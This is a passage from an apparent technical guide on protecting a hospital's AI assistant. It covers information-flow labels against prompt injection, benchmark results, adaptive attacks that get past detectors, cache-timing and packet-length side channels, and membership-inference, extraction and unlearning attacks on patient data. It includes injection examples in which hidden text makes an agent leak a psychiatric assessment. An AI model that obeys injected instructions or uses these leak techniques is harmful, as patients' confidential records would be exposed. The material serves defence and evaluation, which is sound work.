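It is riskier to let a program lower a label on the assumption that it has removed the sensitive parts. Denning and Denning warned that many programs believed to filter out information do not. A supposedly anonymous summary from the assistant may still mention a rare illness and the patient's village, so it should keep the notes' label until a person has read it.

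Approvals take up users' time, and an agent's design determines how many they face. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of a harmless e-mail that lists ten things to do. If the agent opens it without the user's endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions individually. Endorsing the e-mail first reduces this to one decision. Their agent, Prudentia, can use the labels and policies to choose between these approaches. They left out a similar blanket option for declassification because whether a secret may be released depends heavily on the situation. For example, permission to send Keller's discharge date to her physiotherapist does not imply permission to send it to her employer.

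### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each design completed when not under attack.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the whole context, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
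| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows the results of applying the high-water mark to an agent, which can then no longer complete most of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where few actions were restricted in the first place and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

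Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded against any of the designs once checks were on. This result depends on the labels, though. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the collection used it, and a hospital will not have a list of the attacks it will face.

Kolluri and colleagues consider the comparison with an unprotected agent unfair, since in practice such an agent has to ask its user before every action with consequences. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking. With o3-mini, an agent without labels completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals over the whole collection, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks.

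The most current figures are for Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues tested with GPT-6.2 Sol. They assumed the worst about the model: once an injected text reached it, the attacker dictated its output. Without approvals, all 51 attacks succeeded in a permissive sandbox and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. On 17 kinds of everyday office work, each run three times, the results were:

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
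|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |

Nearly all of the loss without approvals came from runs that mixed secret and untrusted inputs. Flowsh completed 6 of these 27 runs and all of the other 24. Much of the hospital's work mixes the two, because a discharge letter draws on the patient's notes and on letters from outside. Flowsh also took 17 to 34% longer than the sandbox and used 17 to 55% more tokens.

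The other designs had smaller drawbacks in some respects. IsolateGPT handled the same requests as an unprotected system, and its overhead was below 30% for about three quarters of them. In tests on teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

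### Detectors and trained resistance

Two other defences need no labels. A detector is a classifier that screens incoming text and removes whatever looks like an injected instruction. Trained resistance comes from further training the model to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over anything it reads in a document. Both are easy to add to an existing assistant and block few legitimate tasks, so they look better than flow control on a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks.

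These defences do much worse against attackers who adapt. Kolluri and colleagues cite work in which adapted attacks got past many of them, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own automated testing system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often overstate protection and that some designs which restrict the agent's actions hold up better. They also found that vaguely worded requests are the most exposed. For example, if a clinician writes "deal with this e-mail", the request doesn't specify an action, so whoever wrote the e-mail can choose one.

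The hospital should still use both. They stop many ordinary attacks before a clinician has to decide on an approval. They also give some protection to the quarantined model, whose answers the labels do not make more accurate.

### Objections to flow control

One objection to these controls is that people want assistants because they can read a message and act on it. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks consist of opening a file and following the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks them by design. Endorsement makes such tasks possible again. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a less drastic separation than quarantine, in which a subordinate agent keeps its tools after reading untrusted text but each call is restricted according to the labels. The hospital's routine tasks are more predictable than those of a general assistant, so a fixed plan should cover most of them.

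Endorsement and approval rely on people paying attention. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Their own tests assumed an approver who never makes a mistake. Fewer requests should help, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether people decide better when they see the labels.

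Another objection is that someone has to write the labels. Some already exist, since the hospital's document store records who may read each note. For e-mail, the sender and recipients can serve as the list of readers, and everything from outside can start as untrusted. Costa and colleagues also label the fields of a message separately, so a date or an amount that outsiders cannot alter can stay trusted even if the body is untrusted. Mixed sources are harder to label. Flowsh gives all the data from one server the same label, so a colleague's e-mail and a stranger's would be labelled alike if both came from the hospital's mail server. A clinician may also paste a paragraph from a referral letter into her own note, where it is then treated as trusted.

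*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input. These would reduce label creep, but the estimates can be wrong, and an attacker would look for cases where they are wrong. A method that Costa and colleagues cite seems safer. It identifies which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so that the answer can carry their label instead of the label of the whole context.

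In a hospital, the most important objection is that permitted flows can carry wrong content. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an e-mail makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent sends it. In the same way, a discharge letter could go to the right doctor and pass every check but contain a wrong dose. A policy can also require the text of a message to be trusted, but then a letter that draws on outside referrals would always need approval. That is probably right for doses and diagnoses, which a clinician should read before they leave the hospital anyway.

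Labels help with the discharge letter, which per-task tool permissions could not protect. In that example, a hidden instruction makes the agent copy a psychiatric assessment into a permitted e-mail to the family doctor. If the quarantined model reads the assessment and the referral letter together, its text takes the join of their labels, which excludes the family doctor because the doctor is not among the assessment's readers. The check then stops the e-mail, provided that the hospital applies the rule about readers even when the clinician herself asked for the letter. Leaving the assessment out of the plan is better still, because the model writing the letter then never receives it.

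## Finding and closing leaks through timing and message length

Flow control can stop a program from writing a secret into a message, but a program can also reveal a secret without writing it anywhere. Denning and Denning describe a program that reads a confidential number and subtracts 1 until it reaches zero, so anyone who times the program can work out the number. They called this kind of path a covert channel and thought such channels would be difficult or impossible to close with flow controls.

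The only technical remedy Denning and Denning knew, which they warned could be prohibitively expensive, was to fix in advance everything an observer could measure. The owner of a job states what resources and how much time it will need. The system reserves those resources and returns the results at exactly the stated time, whether or not the job has finished. The owner then learns nothing new from the running time, but can still see whether the job finished.

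To save time and money, a model service has callers share processors and a cache, and it sends each token as soon as it is ready. These choices can leak information through timing and message length. Researchers usually call such leaks side channels, because no program is sending the information on purpose.

### What a shared cache reveals

The prefix cache makes the first token arrive sooner when a prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. An observer can exploit this only if they can send prompts to the same cache and time the replies. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. For example, a billing clerk might learn that a colleague had just asked the hospital's assistant about Anna Keller. The wording has to match exactly from the first token, so the risk is greatest for prompts built from a fixed template.

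Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into vectors. Its chat model shared the cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem.

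Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and each probe is itself cached, so a second attempt may match only the first probe rather than the unknown prompt. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two laboratory attacks that did better, with average success rates of 89 to 99% using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Gu and colleagues doubted that one of these was a practical threat, because it ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements.

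Most large providers now separate their customers' caches. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates them by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Microsoft's Azure by subscription. The open-source engine vLLM does not separate callers by default, but its operator can add a "salt" to each request, a value that must also match before the engine reuses cached data.

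This separation fails when many people use one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, both directly and through the marketplace OpenRouter, which by default forwards customers' requests under its own account. Direct access showed no sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported a cache hit for every matched prompt from a different user, and response times showed sharing at Fireworks. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of such prompts hit the cache, far below the preset detection threshold of 50%, but long random prompts would not match by chance. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. The hospital's gateway has the same weakness if it forwards everyone's requests under one account.

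### What encrypted packets reveal

The second leak requires no account, only a position on the network path, such as that of an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. TLS encrypts the contents of a message but barely changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

If a service streams one token per message, the message sizes reveal the length of each token. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess text from the sequence of token lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, which hosts models and runs a gateway for them, responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token.

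McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that the sizes and arrival times of messages can reveal a conversation's topic even when a service sends several tokens together. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, then tested them on phrasings not used in training. Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The score was above 98% for 12 of the 28 language models, compared with about 50% for guessing.

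They also estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could find a fifth of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned it. The data cannot support such a precise claim. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test and none had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. That would mean about 13 false alarms for every correct detection, a precision of about 7%. However, the attack improved with more training data, and an observer could also combine several conversations from the same person.

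McDonald and Bar Or collected their results before the providers responded. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied.

Newer work suggests the underlying problem remains. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from ten open models on their own server, so their results do not test the providers' fixes. A classifier given only the response traffic picked the correct type of request from six options, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time. They also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. One agent's traffic was enough to identify the task in 66.5% to 78% of cases, depending on how the team was organised.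 The observer had to know the possible tasks in advance and have labelled examples of each.

The hospital's readmission classifier is easy to protect. It does the same arithmetic for every patient, so the hospital only has to return every probability with the same number of digits.

### Testing for a shared cache

The hospital can check for cache timing leaks with two accounts that should not share a cache. It should test two accounts at the cloud company, and also a clinician's and a clerk's login to the assistant. The procedure follows Gu and colleagues:

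1. Account A sends a long prompt of random letters. Account B sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and records the time to the first token. This is a matched prompt.
2. Account B sends an entirely new random prompt and records the time. This is an unmatched prompt.
3. The tester repeats both steps many times in random order, always with new letters, because every prompt may enter the cache.
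4. The tester compares the two sets of times with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between their cumulative curves:

D = max over t of [F_matched(t) − F_unmatched(t)],

where F(t) is the share of first tokens that arrived within time t. If the accounts share nothing, the curves differ only by chance.

The hospital should first run the test with one account in both roles. If the test does not detect the account's own cache, a negative result for two accounts is little evidence that they don't share one. Gu and colleagues, for example, found no timing difference at DeepSeek even though its service reported cache hits. Some providers return the number of cached tokens with each answer. The tester should check this number too, and the hospital's application should not pass it on to users.

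Timing tests work best when the service is quiet. Pennas and colleagues found that the gap in response time between matched and unmatched prompts grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, but disappears under heavy load because queueing takes up most of the time. A test run during busy hours could therefore miss a leak that is obvious when traffic is light.

The number of prompts depends on how small a gap the hospital wants to detect. For a comparison of averages, each set needs about

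n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

prompts. Here δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of the times in each set, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates that the hospital accepts. Fahey's averages for Fireworks through OpenRouter were 428 milliseconds for unmatched prompts and 386 for matched ones, so δ is 42. Suppose that σ is 100 milliseconds, and that the hospital accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of finding a real leak. Then z₁ is 2.33, z₂ is 1.28, and

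n = 2 × 3.61² × 100² / 42² ≈ 148.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test usually needs somewhat more data to detect a simple shift, so 250 prompts per set, the number both audits used, would be reasonable. Detecting a gap half as large would require four times as many prompts. The average gap also shrinks if the provider spreads requests over several servers with separate caches, because some matched prompts then reach a server that hasn't cached them. Account A can compensate by sending each prompt several times. Gu and colleagues sent each prompt up to 25 times, and one test still cost less than $10.

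### Fixes and what they cost

The first two rows of the table give delays relative to a fully shared cache, which Chu and colleagues measured in a test with long conversations. The last three rows show how much each fix lowered McDonald and Bar Or's score for GPT-4o mini.

| Fix | Cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | First token 50% later with a large Qwen model, 118% later with DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing between users through the cache |
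| Selective sharing (SafeKV) | 12% and 34% later with the same models | Private text that the system mistakes for harmless text |
| Same waiting time for every first token | Most of the speed gained by caching | Whether a response missed the deadline |
| Random padding of each token | A little more data | Timing and number of messages; score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Five tokens per message | Text appears in jumps | Coarser sizes and timing; score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% |
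| Dummy messages | Two to three times the traffic | Part of the original pattern; score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% |

These fixes worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them, so the hospital should test its own service before relying on this fix.

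SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats all newly cached text as private at first. A set of rules, a small language model and, in doubtful cases, the main model then decide whether other users may share it. These checks run in the background, so they don't delay answers. SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did, and prevented more than 94% of attempts to detect sensitive prompts. The small model's accuracy fell to about 50% on long prompts where privacy depended on the context, though a strong main model raised accuracy above 90%. SafeKV also makes shared text private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious. However, the paper describes the trigger inconsistently, once as a rise in the number of different users per cache hit and once as a fall.

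CacheSolidarity, from Pennas and colleagues, limits reuse without judging the text. Once a second user has reused the opening of a prompt, the system stops others from reusing what the first user wrote after that opening. It reused up to 70% more cached text than separate caches did, but it does not stop an attacker whose first guess is right. In a simulation on four collections of real prompts, the first guess was right for about 3% of the prompts containing private information. The risk is greater in a hospital, where a curious clerk may already have a patient's name in mind.

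Separate caches lose some of the benefit of a shared cache, and how much depends on the workload. Gu and colleagues expected them to keep much of the benefit, because different users rarely write the same long opening. In the three collections that Chu and colleagues examined, between 9% and 63% of the text could be reused across users. Most of the text the hospital's users share is probably the system prompt, which contains no patient data. The application can limit sharing to the system prompt by inserting a different random string for each user directly after it. Because matching stops at the first difference, nobody can match another user's request, but each user's own conversation still benefits from the cache. The hospital can do this without the cloud company's help.

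### Random delay and fixed sizes

Adding a random delay to every response looks like a cheap way to hide cache hits. If R is the delay and it does not depend on the cache, the gap between the averages stays the same:

E[T_unmatched + R] − E[T_matched + R] = E[T_unmatched] − E[T_matched] = δ.

The delay only makes each measurement noisier, and an observer can compensate by taking more measurements. In the earlier example, a delay anywhere between zero and one second would raise σ from 100 to about 305 milliseconds and n from 148 to about 1,380, so the observer would need about nine times as many prompts. Every user would wait half a second longer on average, which is about 12 times what the cache saves.

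Averaging is harder when the observer wants to know about one particular prompt, because each probe may put that prompt in the cache. The observer then has to wait until the cache drops it and someone else sends it again. This may happen many times a day for a standard template, but never for a question that a clinician asks once.

Random padding has a similar weakness. It obscures the size of each message, but an answer consists of hundreds of messages, and much of the randomness cancels out in their total. If every message is padded to the same size L, the observer measures L regardless of the text, and the average of a thousand measurements is still L. Holding every first token until the same deadline hides differences in timing in the same way, but the deadline has to be later than almost all the slow responses, so this fix loses most of the cache's speed.

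Fixed sizes do not hide the number of messages or when they arrive. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed everything related to size from their data, they could still identify the agents' task in 54 to 59% of cases, against 10% by chance. To hide the timing as well, a service must send messages of one size at a constant rate, with dummy messages when it has nothing to send. This is close to the remedy from 1979, and it still adds a lot of overhead to a chat that a clinician is reading on screen. For such a chat, larger batches with random padding are a reasonable compromise.

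The hospital can leak less information from the agent that drafts discharge letters, because nobody watches the text appear. The service can wait until a letter is complete and pad it to a multiple of four kilobytes. If no letter exceeds 16 kilobytes, an observer sees one of only four sizes, so the size of each letter reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The arrival time would still hint at how long the letter took to write, but the service can make this hint less precise by releasing finished letters only once a minute.

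## Protecting the people in the training data

Even if the hospital's service leaks nothing through timing or message length, its answers still carry information about the patients whose records went into it. The readmission classifier is a kind of statistical database. Fitting it means finding the 21 parameters that satisfy 21 equations, one for each parameter j:

Σ pᵢxᵢⱼ = Σ yᵢxᵢⱼ, summed over all patients i.

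Here xᵢⱼ is patient i's value for input j (always 1 for the constant b), yᵢ is 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the model's probability. The right-hand side is a total over confidential records, such as the combined age of everyone who was readmitted. The patients' outcomes affect the parameters only through 21 such totals. Denning and Denning showed how easily a questioner can use totals to learn about a single person.

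### Subtracting one total from another

Their example is a table of secret political contributions.

| Name | Sex | Occupation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | M | Journalist | $3,000 |
| Baker | M | Journalist | $500 |
| Charles | M | Entrepreneur | $1 |
| Darwin | F | Journalist | $5,000 |
| Engel | F | Scientist | $1,000 |
| Fenwick | M | Scientist | $20,000 |
| Gary | F | Doctor | $2,000 |
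| Hart | M | Lawyer | $10,000 |

Users can ask for counts and totals but cannot see individual rows. The system refuses any query that matches fewer than two people or more than six. The upper limit is needed because a total for everyone except Darwin would expose her as surely as a total for her alone.

The questioner knows that Darwin is a journalist and suspects that she is the only woman among them. A query about female journalists would match one person, so the system would refuse it. These four queries are all allowed:

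1. How many people are journalists? Three.
2. How many are male journalists? Two, so Darwin is the only woman.
3. How much did the journalists give in total? $8,500.
4. How much did the male journalists give? $3,500.

Darwin therefore gave $8,500 − $3,500 = $5,000. The condition "male journalist" is a tracker, which adds enough other people to a forbidden query to make it acceptable. The questioner then subtracts them from the result.

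This tracker works only for Darwin, but a general tracker works for anyone. If the database has n records and the smallest permitted query matches k of them, any condition T that matches between 2k and n − 2k records will do. For a condition C that matches too few people,

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T).

T and "not T" together cover everybody once, and the first two queries count the people in C one extra time. In the table, "journalist or doctor" matches four people and can serve as T. To find out what the only lawyer gave, the questioner computes $20,500 + $31,001 − $10,500 − $31,001 = $10,000. Each of the four queries matches four or five people. Denning and Denning report that often more than 99% of all possible conditions can serve as general trackers.

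### The controls of 1979

Raising the minimum query size does little to stop trackers, which can work even when k is close to half the database.

Another idea was to refuse a query that shares too many records with an earlier one. The system would have to compare each query with every previous one, and the limit can still fail. Suppose no two people in a table gave the same amount, and a questioner asks for the largest contribution by a journalist and then for the largest by a woman. If both answers are $5,000, the questioner can infer that the person who gave $5,000 is both a journalist and a woman, even though the two queries have only her record in common.

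A system can also distort its answers. If it adds fresh random noise each time, a questioner can repeat the question and average the noise away, as with random delays. The error in the average of m answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so noise of about $1,000 falls to $100 after 100 repetitions and to $10 after 10,000. The system can prevent this by deriving the noise from the data, so that a repeated question gets the same answer. But the questioner can sometimes get around this by comparing answers to different queries.

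Random sampling did best. For each record that matches a query, the system uses a repeatable random rule to decide whether to include it. A tracker finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another, and the errors of the large numbers remain in the result. If 101 and 100 are each uncertain by 1, their difference of 1 is uncertain by 2. In a simulation that kept about 94% of the matching records, ordinary counts stayed within 1% of their true values, while counts obtained with trackers were wrong by several hundred per cent. The noise therefore hardly affects studies of large groups but makes trackers too inaccurate to isolate one person. Denning and Denning recommended combining sampling with a minimum query size.

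The remaining option was to store records in fixed groups and allow queries only about whole groups. Subtracting one answer from another then isolates nothing smaller than a group. This is safer, but badly chosen groups make the statistics useless, and staff have to rearrange the groups whenever records change.

### How much noise is enough

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved a limit that applies to every method of distorting answers. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n patients, such as whether the patient was treated for addiction. A questioner may name any group of patients and ask how many have the bit set. Each answer is an equation with the patients' bits as unknowns. If the errors are much smaller than √n, after enough questions the only databases that fit all the answers are nearly identical to the real one, and a computer can find one in a reasonable time.

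For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so a system that answers questions without restriction and is never off by more than a few patients reveals almost the whole column. The attacker must be able to ask many questions and choose nearly arbitrary groups of patients. To prevent the attack, a database must either answer few questions or add a lot of noise to its answers.

By this reasoning, one version of the hospital's classifier is fairly safe to publish. Its parameters amount to 21 equations about thousands of patients, far too few to solve for individual records. The assistant has billions of parameters, so it could store much more information about each patient.

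### Two attacks on a trained model

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Zhou and colleagues count it among the risks that carried over from older prediction services to language-model services. Membership inference can do harm without revealing any text. If the hospital fine-tuned a model only on psychiatric notes, proof that Anna Keller's note was among them would show that she was a psychiatric patient.

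The simplest method uses the fact that models usually give higher probabilities to text they trained on. But a bland, predictable note gets a high probability anyway. A stronger attack, LiRA, corrects for this with reference models, half of them trained with the record and half without it. It then computes

Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

where s is how well the target model predicts the record, and p_in and p_out are how likely that score would be for a model trained with and without it. A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training data.

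Researchers usually report an AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also report the share of training records the attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1% of outside records. This measure is more relevant to an attacker who wants to be sure about one person.

Extraction attacks go further and recover the training text itself. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether the model outputs the next 50.

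### Evidence from large pretraining sets

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of membership inference at scale in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, on web text. The LiRA attack beat guessing, but when they trained in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset suited to the model's size, its AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model. Retraining a model with different random choices could reverse the verdict on an individual record, and many verdicts were no more stable than a coin flip.

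Repeating training data made the attack stronger. The attack's AUC against one small model was 0.620 after one pass over the whole dataset, and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

A model may still reproduce its training text even when membership inference against it performs poorly. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of membership inference and that of training-text extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that two of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models appear to have memorised most of several books, though the amount varied widely by book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text from four commercial models of 2025, though most experiments recovered no more than a tenth of a book.

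The results for books probably overstate the risk to a patient's letter that ended up on the web, because popular books appear in many copies and quotations, whereas the letter might appear once. But tests that count only exact copies understate the risk, because a copy with one changed comma exposes a diagnosis just as much. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes.

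### Evidence from small fine-tuning sets

The 2025 survey *Beyond Data Privacy* describes membership inference as much more effective against fine-tuned models than against pretrained ones. One likely reason is that developers usually train on fine-tuning data several times.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids the computation reference models require. The attacker shows the model a reworded or partly hidden version of a record and measures how much this helps it predict the original. It helps little if the model has already learned the record in training. The attack reached an AUC of 0.942 on a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on medical questions and answers. It also worked against models in which only an adapter had been trained, with scores of up to 0.83.

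At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the attack on the medical data found only 17% of the training records. If half the people on an attacker's list were in the data, about 95% of those flagged would really be in it, compared with about 15% if only one in a hundred were. The attack needs the probability of each token, which only the model engineer may read under the hospital's access matrix, so a clerk who sees only text would find the attack harder to carry out.

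Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested extraction in a case very close to the hospital's. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. When they prompted it with parts of those records, its 10,000 responses contained 3,192 correct items of protected health information: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Not all of these would identify a patient, since the names can include doctors who signed reports.

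An attacker who already knows more of a record is much more likely to extract text from it. When the prompt contained 50 tokens of a record, 2.3% of responses included a run of 30 tokens copied from it. With 500 tokens, 28% did. The original model, before fine-tuning, produced such copies in 7% of responses to 500-token prompts, presumably because clinical notes repeat stock phrases, so fine-tuning accounts for only about three quarters of the copying at that length.

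Two common precautions turned out to be weaker than they look. One is to remove identifiers automatically before training. Li and colleagues read 200 of the responses that overlapped most clearly with the records and found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed, plus 98 other sensitive details that such a tool would not look for, including histories of substance use and remarks about relatives. The other precaution is to stop training before the model overfits. In a related model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

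### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

If Keller withdraws her consent and the hospital refits the classifier without her record, anyone who has both versions can compare them to learn about her, much as the questioner learned about Darwin. The simplest case is an average. If 100 patients stayed an average of 6 days, and the 99 who remain after the deletion averaged 5.848 days, Keller stayed 600 − 579 = 21 days.

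Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extended this subtraction to whole records. For a linear regression with parameters β⁺ before the deletion of record x and β⁻ after it,

V(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx.

V is a matrix that describes how the inputs vary together, and α is a single unknown number, so the left-hand side gives every value in the deleted record multiplied by α. The attacker can estimate V well from similar public data, without the training data. The regression's constant term acts as an input that always equals 1, so its entry in the result is α, and the attacker divides the whole result by that entry to recover the record.

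The attack was nearly perfect for linear regression. The equation holds only approximately for other models, including logistic regressions like the hospital's, but Bertran and colleagues also used it to recover recognisable images from simple image classifiers. Membership inference against a single version of a linear model did little better than guessing. The common view that simple models are safe is therefore reasonable for a single release, but not when the provider honours deletion requests and publishes the updated models.

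Language models have the same weakness. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned models, removed a tenth of the data, and trained again from the original weights, so that nothing from the removed passages remained. They then combined the probabilities that the two versions gave to each next token:

log q = log p_after + w(log p_before − log p_after), with w greater than 1.

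The formula gives more weight to tokens that became less likely after the deletion, since these are the most characteristic of the removed text. The attacker knew the first half of each removed passage and could read token probabilities from both versions of the model. With Microsoft's small model Phi-1.5, on one collection, the attack recovered the second half of 22.4% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.1% for an attack that used only the old version. With Llama 2 the gain was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

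Deleting several records at once helps with a linear model, because the subtraction then yields only a mixture of them. It may not help with a language model, since Wu and colleagues found that the amount of removed data made little difference. The hospital's access matrix already blocks callers from the old versions. The hospital should also avoid publishing the classifier's parameters more than once, because it cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded. Rounding the probabilities also helps, because a caller who gets exact ones can work out the parameters.

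### What differential privacy guarantees

These attacks succeed because a model changes noticeably when one record is added or removed. Dwork and colleagues proposed a definition in 2006 that limits this change. A randomised procedure M, such as a training run or a noisy count, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

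Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. This guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or how much computing power they have.

Epsilon is easier to judge when read as a limit on what an attacker can learn. If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply the attacker's odds that Keller's record was in the data by at most e^ε.

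| Epsilon | Odds multiplied by at most | Greatest confidence, starting from 50% | Greatest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

For a simple total, the system can meet the definition by adding noise of typical size s/ε, where s is the most that one person can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so a count at ε = 1 needs noise of about 1. In the 1979 table, one person could change a total by $20,000. Noise of that size would hide Darwin's $5,000, but it would also make the journalists' total of $8,500 useless. In a database of a million donors, the same noise would hardly matter. Differential privacy therefore reduces the relative accuracy of statistics more for small groups than for large ones.

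The definition also accounts for someone averaging out the noise over repeated answers. When someone gets several answers computed from the same records, the epsilons of those answers add up. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10, so the strong guarantee for each release almost disappears for the whole set. A more careful calculation brings the total down to about 5.9 if the hospital accepts a δ of one in 100,000. Either way, the provider has to set a total budget in advance and stop answering when it runs out.

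Further computation on a private result causes no additional privacy loss, provided that it does not use the original records again. A filter that checks the model's answers against those records would break this condition.

### Clipping and noise during training

In ordinary training, each batch of records shifts the model's weights a little. Developers change this procedure to train a model privately. The standard method, DP-SGD, performs each update as follows.

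1. The program picks a random batch, in which every record has the same small chance of being included.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record, which is the direction in which that record alone would push the weights.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length R:

   gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, R / ‖gᵢ‖).

With a clipping limit of R = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same. The training program sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σR to every component of the sum. It then divides the noisy sum by the batch size B and uses the result to update the weights. A separate program, the accountant, adds the update's privacy loss to the running total.

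Clipping makes the noise effective. Without it, an unusual record, such as one about a rare disease, would change the weights more than other records, and no fixed amount of noise could be guaranteed to hide its effect. Random batches also help because an attacker can't know which updates used a given record.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained in this way from the start. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and σ was 0.614. After 100,000 updates, the accountant's total was ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion. Google detected no exact or approximate memorisation in a test of roughly a million training samples, whereas its earlier Gemma models all had detectable amounts.

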